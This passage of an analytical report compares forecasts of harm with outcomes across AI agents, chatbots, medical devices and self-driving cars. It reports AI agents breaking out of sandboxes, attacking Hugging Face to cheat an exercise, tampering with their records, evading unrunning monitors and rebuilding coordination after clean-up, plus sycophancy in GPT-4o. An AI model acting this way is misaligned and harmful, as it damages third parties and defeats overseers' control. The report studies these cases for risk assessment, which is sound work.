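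| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service, which had crashed | Staff closed the known flaws, and exercises resumed on 7 July |

Agents were back online on 8 July. At least one team at OpenAI had evidence by late May that the specification was false, and that evidence was a much better predictor of July's events than any general estimate of how often sandboxes fail.

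The responders to the alert of 27 June correctly identified what the agents were doing, but the exercise continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes this alert. Hindsight can make other such signals look more obvious than they were, and OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff investigated and rightly dismissed.

OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI was not using that system on these exercises, and has since used the incident to improve its monitoring. The result shows that monitoring could have helped, but the system did not predict the break-in beforehand.

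Anthropic had earlier reported milder misbehaviour of the same kinds in its models, without indicating how severe it could become. Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview recklessly searched for users' credentials. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this serious.

It had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. When it built one after the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly in about 30%. Running such a test beforehand could therefore have given a warning. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% rate may not apply to real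 systems.

Outsiders had also seen some of the danger. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's disclosure, argues that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already indicated that the models were capable of such an attack. It treats their choice to attack as a separate matter. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the security think tank IST, describes exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants played out a loss of control at an AI company. The exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

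Ten days before the break-in began, a United Nations scientific panel on AI warned in its preliminary report of 1 July 2026, as quoted by Rudaw, that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The warning was accurate, but the panel named no system, harm or period, so it identified a hazard without forecasting an event.

### How often agents stopped

Bouke reviewed 22 incidents, published between January 2025 and September 2026, in which agents exceeded or tried to exceed their permitted limits. Twelve happened in evaluations and only one in ordinary deployment. In 19 of the 22, an environment meant to be isolated had open network access, sometimes along with another weakness such as an exposed password.

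| What the agent did | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Continued | 13 |
| Not reported | 5 |
| Stopped on recognising that its targets were real | 2 |
| Tried to stop, but the software did not let it | 1 |
| Reported the matter to outsiders without permission | 1 |

In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task, but a misconfiguration prevented the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Its outcome alone would not distinguish it from the agents that never tried to stop.

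A second coder agreed with 77% of the classifications of stopping (kappa = 0.62). The two coders agreed in only 55% of cases about whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules. Many of the published accounts don't give enough information to tell.

The review covers only incidents, so it leaves out agents that gave up before doing anything forbidden. Its figures therefore also do not show that agents usually carry on when they should stop. Likewise, 19 out of 22 does not measure how much open access raises the risk, for the same reason that incident catalogues could not measure the risk of broad permissions.

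Bouke also proposes a way to calculate how the risk builds up over repeated attempts. Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a constant chance *e* of causing an effect outside its limits, *g* of stopping safely and *s* of completing the task properly. If it can continue indefinitely, the chance that it eventually causes an outside effect is

e / (e + g + s).

For an impossible task, s is zero. If e is 1%, an agent that never gives up has a 63% chance of causing an outside effect within 100 attempts, and will eventually cause one. If the agent instead has a 9% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, the eventual risk is only 10%. This helps explain why impossible tasks and persistent agents were such a bad combination at OpenAI. Giving agents an acceptable way to stop may help a good deal. Bouke cites a benchmark of contradictory coding tasks on which GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but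 only 9% of the time when it could refer the task to a person.

The value of e is the chance that the agent tries something forbidden multiplied by the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. Separating the two would require developers to report the attempts that the environment blocked, which the 22 incident reports generally do not include. The UN panel has since published a brief calling for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine. According to Bouke, the brief treated OpenAI's case as an early warning of loss of human control.

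### METR's forecast, two months earlier

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is a broader assessment of the danger from AI companies' own agents. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored them. METR asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates on its own and the people in charge neither know about it nor have allowed it. It combined behavioural evidence about the models with design evidence about their safeguards, under three headings that METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises.

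| | METR's findings for early 2026 | What happened at OpenAI in July |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Agents could complete some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were weaker at strategy and stealth | Agents found unknown flaws and coordinated hundreds of others, leaving a large record of messages |
| Motive | Agents often deceived or overreached to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no extreme attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios | Agents attacked another company in order to cheat on an exercise |
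| Opportunity | Monitoring caught many problems, but its quality varied and it could be disabled or fooled | The monitor of models' reasoning was not running on the exercise, and staff let it continue after an alert |

METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

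The July incident supports METR's account of motive especially well. The agents overreached because they had a hard task, as METR had found in earlier cases, and Wijk and colleagues found no sign of wider ambition in the agents' stated reasons for tampering with their records. The incident fits the definition of a rogue deployment less well, because OpenAI had started the agents itself and knew they were running, although it didn't know they were working together or what they were doing to Hugging Face.

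The events of July did not contradict METR's conclusion that such a deployment would not be robust, but they hardly tested it, because the agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than survive a shutdown. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the exercise, and by 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with that family of models. The conclusion also depended on the company making a serious effort to investigate, and for three weeks after the alert of 27 June, OpenAI did not recognise how much was at stake.

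In the earlier clean-up, on 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the agents' access and cleared their messages, but new agents built another message board within two days of the exercises resuming. OpenAI notes that the new agents' model had been trained while the earlier board existed, so the clean-up did not remove anything the model may have learned in that training. METR's conclusion did not address this kind of persistence.

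METR's judgement that a small deployment was "plausible" would have been just as defensible if there had been no incident in July. METR's summary gave no probability, and the assessment covered agents from February and March, while the main model in the attack was in training in May and June. METR also acknowledges that companies could withdraw from the study without public notice, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026. If that one gives a probability for a stated period, whether an incident occurs in that period will be some evidence of how accurate the forecast was.

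## Harm from chatbots with little access or autonomy

The agents in the sandbox incidents could run code and reach other people's machines. An ordinary chatbot ranks near the bottom of most autonomy scales because it responds only when its user writes, and most of its replies only put text on a screen. If risk closely followed access and autonomy, chatbots would do very little harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

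**Sycophancy** is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

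The cause was the model's training. OpenAI trains a model by having it answer prompts, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

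OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published three days earlier, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It did not mention that some of OpenAI's testers had doubts. The later account reports what each check before release found.

| Check before release | What it found |
|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
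| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly concerned malicious users; none tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI released the new version because of good metrics and positive signals from users, although a few experts were uneasy about it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, staff could see problems with the model's behaviour. They changed its standing instructions late that night and on Monday began returning users to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

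The user trial was a poor check because it measured much the same thing that the new training signal rewarded. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test of approval, whether or not it is good for people. The trial also looked at average ratings, which can miss harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. At that rate, a trial of 10,000 people would include about 15 such users in a week, too few to noticeably affect the average.

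The expert testers came closest to a correct forecast, although their main concern was the model's tone and style. OpenAI has not published how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight to give that unease. The episode shows that a bad behaviour can pass several kinds of test and reach a vast number of users, but neither account includes a count of the people harmed.

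### What the lawsuits allege

Families have made much graver claims about companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or some other character. In late 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI, whose users create and talk to such characters. Other families also sued. The company settled multiple lawsuits in early 2026, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Because of the settlements, no court decided in those cases whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

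Similar suits against OpenAI are still under way, and a California court consolidated 12 of them in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the original motion concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By December the group had grown to 33 cases.

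One of the newer cases is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and his father told reporters that the family never worried about it. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced dark existential ideas unprompted, and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that his father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions.

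The table separates what plaintiffs allege from what OpenAI itself has acknowledged.

| Claim | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Character.AI's chatbots led minors to harm or kill themselves | Alleged by families; settled |
| ChatGPT contributed to particular deaths | Alleged by families; still in court |
| Putting emotional intimacy before safety made ChatGPT a defective product | Alleged by families; OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product |
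| GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency | Acknowledged by OpenAI, which calls such cases rare |
| Safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations | Acknowledged by OpenAI |

Whether a chatbot counts as a product or a service matters because product liability law sets stricter standards, as The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) explains. If it counts as a product, the court would also consider its design, not just its replies. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

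Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for claiming that harmful products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. In another suit, which does not concern companionship, parents allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

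### Character.AI's chat records

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, as the winning bidder for the platform, at over $32 million. The service is to continue. The court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. In a later article, Harrison Dupré attributes the bankruptcy to running costs that exceeded revenue as well as to legal fees, so it is not evidence about harm either way.

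The sale did expose the danger that users' chats could pass to a buyer, which is separate from what a chatbot can persuade people to do. Attorneys general of 42 states tried to block the sale, and say Character.AI holds the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The company says no under-18 accounts or data will go to the buyer, and adults' chats will move only so that adults can keep using the service.

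In a test by two consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes this from the attorneys general's filing. The testers could observe the promise, but only someone who knew how the company stored its chats could tell that it was false.

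### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentages of users who show signs of distress in their chats. The third column applies these percentages to 800 million weekly users, Dataconomy's (2025) approximate total for the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
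|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

These figures measure exposure rather than harm. Any group of 800 million people will include many in crisis, and the estimates do not show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed those people. The categories also overlap, so the rows should not be added together.

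False alarms are another problem, and OpenAI accepts some to catch more real cases. If its software wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 unaffected users, those errors alone would account for 400,000 of the 560,000 people in the first row.

OpenAI published the estimates with an updated GPT-5 model, and the model's results allow a rough check of whether tests predict behaviour in real use. In tests on difficult mental health conversations, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92%, so unsatisfactory replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The table compares reductions calculated this way with OpenAI's estimates for real conversations.

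| Subject | Reduction in difficult tests | Estimated reduction in use |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 80% |

The tests correctly predicted all three improvements but overstated two of them. The improvements were also fairly easy to predict, because OpenAI had trained the model to meet the same standards it used for grading. Those standards are open to dispute, since clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases.

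### Studies with a comparison group

To learn whether chatbots cause harm, researchers need to compare similar people who had different experiences with them. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a randomised trial in March 2025 in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot, and what they discussed. Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever group they were in.

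The trial was randomised, but that finding is weaker than a randomised result because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT. Loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether people would have been better off without one.

Experiments by Myra Cheng and co-authors, released in October 2025, give better evidence about sycophancy itself. The researchers randomly assigned 1,604 people to receive sycophantic or less agreeable replies about personal conflicts, and some of the participants discussed a real quarrel of their own. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the replies higher and were more willing to use the chatbot again, which helps explain why OpenAI's user trial gave no warning.

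Neither study says much about suicide or psychosis, which are too rare for experiments of this size. Suppose that a chatbot doubled the risk of some disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 over the course of a study. By the usual formula, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about

7.85 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / (0.0001)² ≈ 235,000

people in each group. It would also be unethical to assign vulnerable people to a chatbot that researchers suspected of harming them. Companies could compare users before and after an update instead, but they would need to know what happened to those users outside the chat.

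### Why single-turn tests miss harm that builds up

Many safety tests send a model one message and grade one reply. Let q(t) be the chance that reply number t is harmful. A single-turn test estimates only q(1), while the chance of at least one harmful reply in a conversation with T replies is

1 − (1 − q(1)) × (1 − q(2)) × … × (1 − q(T)),

if each q(t) is the chance given that no earlier reply was harmful. If q stays at 0.1%, a conversation with 200 replies has an 18% chance of including a harmful one. If q rises to 1% after the hundredth reply, the chance is 67%. A single-turn test would give the same reassuring 0.1% in both cases.

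The rate can rise during a long conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as the conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages. By October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models behaved reliably more than 95% of the time in a set of long conversations chosen for their difficulty.

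Replies that are acceptable individually can sometimes cause harm together. If a chatbot sympathises with every complaint a user makes about colleagues for two months, the user may come to believe that everyone at work is an enemy, though a grader would have passed each reply. The danger can also be spread across separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look harmless unless the reader knows what the user wrote in an earlier conversation.

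OpenAI's remedy is a model that writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can consult for a limited time. OpenAI says safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others, in tests that spanned several conversations. It does not give the starting rates, so readers cannot work out how often the model still fails.

A test with a fixed script also leaves out the user's reaction. A flattering reply changes what the person writes next, which affects the model's next reply. Deployment simulation only partly solves this, because the new model adds one reply to a conversation that an older model helped to shape. In February 2026 OpenAI announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Their value will depend on whether the simulated user responds as a distressed person would.

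### Which features belong on the list

These cases can be seen as a failure of design-based assessment. OpenAI's accounts of the April update mention no new tools or permissions, so someone reviewing only permissions would have had no reason to raise the risk estimate. The scores that Cihon and colleagues apply to code would give a chatbot the safest rating for human involvement, because it consults its user at every step. That rating relies on the user to act as a check on the system, but in a long conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, the user is the person in danger, and their judgement may be getting worse.

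Defenders of design review can reply that the lists of features were too short. They can say that an assessor would have seen the danger by asking whether the product had memory, was trained on user approval, limited session length and had minors among its users. An assessor can establish all of this without running the product. But the reply is convincing only if people had named those features before the harm was known.

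In February 2023 Microsoft limited the length of chats with its Bing chatbot after finding that long sessions could lead to strange and unhelpful replies. In October 2023 Mrinank Sharma and co-authors, many of them at Anthropic, reported that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and that training on such preferences could make models more sycophantic. In August 2024 OpenAI warned in its safety document for GPT-4o that users might become emotionally reliant on the model, and that its ability to remember details could add to this. The Setzer lawsuit drew attention to the risks to minors in October 2024.

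OpenAI also knew about sycophancy in particular. Its published rules for models included a passage on avoiding sycophancy in a version dated 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, according to a link preserved by Longterm Wiki. OpenAI concedes that staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

The fuller list could therefore have identified the hazards without hindsight, but it would have been less useful for forecasting harm. It would also have flagged most popular chatbots of 2025, because they remembered their users, allowed long sessions and attracted teenagers. An assessor could not have used it to predict that the version of GPT-4o released on 25 April would be much worse than the one before it, because OpenAI had already used feedback from users in training and the harm came from a change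 in the balance between training signals.

OpenAI could have used the list to decide what to test. A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the April update, since the change was obvious to staff within days of release. OpenAI has since said that it will treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. But measuring a behaviour does not guarantee a good forecast of it. For example, OpenAI's forecast of emotional dependence for GPT-5.4 was far too low.

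## Medical devices and self-driving cars

Makers of medical devices and self-driving cars have to report certain failures to a regulator, so researchers can compare what was known about a product before release with what went wrong afterwards. Researchers sometimes also know how much people used the product, which is information the agent catalogues lacked.

### Clearing a device because it resembles another

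Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices on the US market reached it through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale (the predicate). Reviewers compare what the two devices are for and how they work. Manufacturers may submit test results, but the route does not require them to try the device on new patients, so the assessment is largely based on design. A separate route for novel devices, De Novo, requires independent evidence that the device is safe and effective.

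*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates. Suppose the FDA clears a program that marks possible fractures on X-rays because it resembles an earlier program, which itself resembled an earlier one. Nobody may have tested any of the three on new patients. Resemblance is also a weaker guide for AI than for a surgical clamp. Two fracture programs can have the same purpose and inputs but make very different mistakes because their developers trained them on different X-rays.

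### How often manufacturers recalled AI devices

If clearance by resemblance misses problems, some of them should show up later as recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) compares 950 cleared devices with the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these.

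Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Part of that could be an artefact, since recently cleared devices haven't been on the market long enough to have later recalls. But the recall rate still fell over time when the calculation allowed for how long each device had been on the market. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, then about 1.6% a year over the next two years, and about 0.9% a year over the two after that.

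Lee and colleagues also recorded whether the FDA's public summary of each device reported any clinical validation, either on old patient data or in a trial with new patients. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled as devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The two groups also differ in other ways, but the result may be evidence that testing behaviour provides information that comparing designs does not.

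*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers an overlapping set of 903 devices and reports a similar gap and a larger one.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
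| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Hardware can break in ways that software can't, and a clinical study of the software would not necessarily prevent those failures. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other features, the raw threefold gap in recalls between devices without and with clinical studies shrank to a factor of about 1.3. For a typical device, they estimated a 4.9% chance of a recall in the first year without a study and 3.7% with one, but the uncertainty around each figure was far larger than the difference.

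The size of the manufacturer matters too. In Lee and colleagues' data, companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Another explanation is that large companies sell more copies, so more doctors can notice a fault. To decide between the two, researchers would need to know how many patients each device had examined. Neither study has that figure; they record only how long a device has been on sale, which is a rough measure of exposure.

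"Clinical study" is also a loose category. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that design details were given for only 4 of the 13 recalled devices that had a study. Recalls measure corrections rather than injuries, so a careful manufacturer may have more of them than a careless one.

Some faults depend on the people using the device. Among the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, the problem reported for the most devices concerned use, including failure to use the software as the manufacturer expected. A reviewer comparing two designs will not see such problems, nor will a tester running the software on stored images.

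### A sepsis model outside its developer's tests

A developer's own test results can be misleading even when the tests use real patients. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an **AUC** of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

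In 2021 Andrew Wong and co-authors at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The AUC was 0.63. The results below are for the alert threshold they examined.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| **Model raised an alert** | 843 hits | 6,128 false alarms |
| **No alert** | 1,709 misses | 29,775 correct all-clears |

At Michigan, the model caught a third of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. It also fell short elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so the best of them only matched the top of Epic's range. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models tended to do worse and vary more in outside tests than in Epic's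 own.

Epic has since replaced that version, which used the same fixed weights at every hospital. The second version, released in November 2022, is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a more recent definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These are much higher than the 0.63 found at Michigan, but the difference is not an exact measure of improvement because the hospitals and the definition of sepsis also differ.

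Even a good model can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the model catches 40 of them but also raises an alarm for 15% of the 950 without it. That makes about 143 false alarms, so only 22% of its alerts are correct. The four health systems did see many alerts, a low share of them correct, and the results varied considerably between systems. The study therefore advises each hospital to test the model on its own patients. Many hospitals have not done this with such tools.

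### What the SAE levels describe

Self-driving cars have a well-known scale of autonomy, published by the engineering body SAE International.

| Level | Who does the driving |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | A person drives. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed |
| 2 | The car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment |
| 3 | The car drives itself in specified conditions, but a person must take over when it asks |
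| 4 | The car does all the driving in certain conditions, with no human supervision |
| 5 | The car can drive anywhere a person could; no such car exists |

SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a leaflet on the standard, explains that the levels describe the driver's role while the system is switched on. The five levels that Feng and colleagues proposed for agents are similar in this respect. The SAE levels don't measure quality or danger, though people often read them that way. A slow shuttle in a car park and a taxi in San Francisco could both be level 4. *Driving Automation Definitions* notes that the levels apply to features rather than whole vehicles, because one car may have several. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) adds that a car at any level may have crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking.

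More human involvement does not guarantee fewer crashes either. At level 2, the driver has the tedious job of supervising a car that rarely needs help. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, warns that drivers lose attention and trust the system too much.

### Where 275 million miles comes from

The level does not show how safe a car is, so the alternative is to drive it and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a car would have to drive for the count to show how safe it is.

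American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse would take a run without a death of about

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ **275 million miles**.

Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths did occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would require about 96 of them, which at the human rate would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are much more common, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate was no higher than the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show before release that self-driving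 cars were safe enough.

A message on a system safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that nobody starts from ignorance, because developers take many precautions in the design. The useful question is therefore how much the driving adds to existing confidence. Suppose a design review leaves an assessor 90% sure that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, with a 10% chance that it is double. After 100 million miles without a death, the probability of the higher rate falls to about 1.4%. An assessor who started at 50% for each would still put it at 11%. These figures are invented, but they show how design evidence can reduce the number of miles needed, and that the result depends on whether the initial 90% was justified.

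### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis, which had covered 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but the taxis reached it while carrying the public. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, and Waymo changed it many times over those miles. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to compare deaths alone and publishes rates for more common outcomes.

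| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The top row implies that the self-driving cars had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

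The comparison depends on the human crash rates, which Waymo calculated from police crash records and official mileage for the same areas. Waymo left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

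The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. That is reasonable for comparing Waymo with existing traffic, but a buyer might prefer a comparison with a sober person in a new car. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly provides this. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Waymo worked on the study with the insurer Swiss Re.

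The IIHS study of July 2026 is more independent. Its researchers reviewed the crash reports that companies filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates, then judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Of the 736 crashes on public roads, 22% qualified. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The reduction in all qualifying crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

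Even this study had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not miles driven, and Waymo's competitors do not publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of them. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general problem, since the operator has the best data and also an interest in the result. They caution against ranking companies by California's records of how often a test car's automation was disengaged, because each company chose its own routes and conditions. They also stress that a result holds only for the kinds of road and weather in which the cars drove.

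Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the streets where they operate. They also count against a general rule that risk rises with autonomy, because the driverless car did better. But an average can hide particular dangers. A critic in the same mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that people also care about negligent driving and about "risk hot-spots", where a system that is safer overall puts some group in more danger.

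### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped, then drove on while the arm was still out.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting behind a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car moved.

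| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the new release across most of its fleet |
| 22 September | The first known case, which Waymo's monitoring picked up |
| 17 October | NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opens an investigation after media reports |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

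Police had issued 12 citations by then, but no car had hit anyone, so none of these cases appears in the crash rates. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company's safety chief mentions both the recall and a pedestrian injury rate 12 times lower than that of human drivers in the same statement, and the two are consistent.

A careful reader of the design might have noticed that one rule required the car to stay stopped for a school bus and another required it to get out of a bus's way, although both rules had been in place before August without this trouble. Running the new release through recorded encounters with school buses would have been a more direct check. The millions of miles driven by earlier releases were little help in predicting the fault because it was new. The SAE level was no help either, because the cars were at level 4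 before, during and after the fault.

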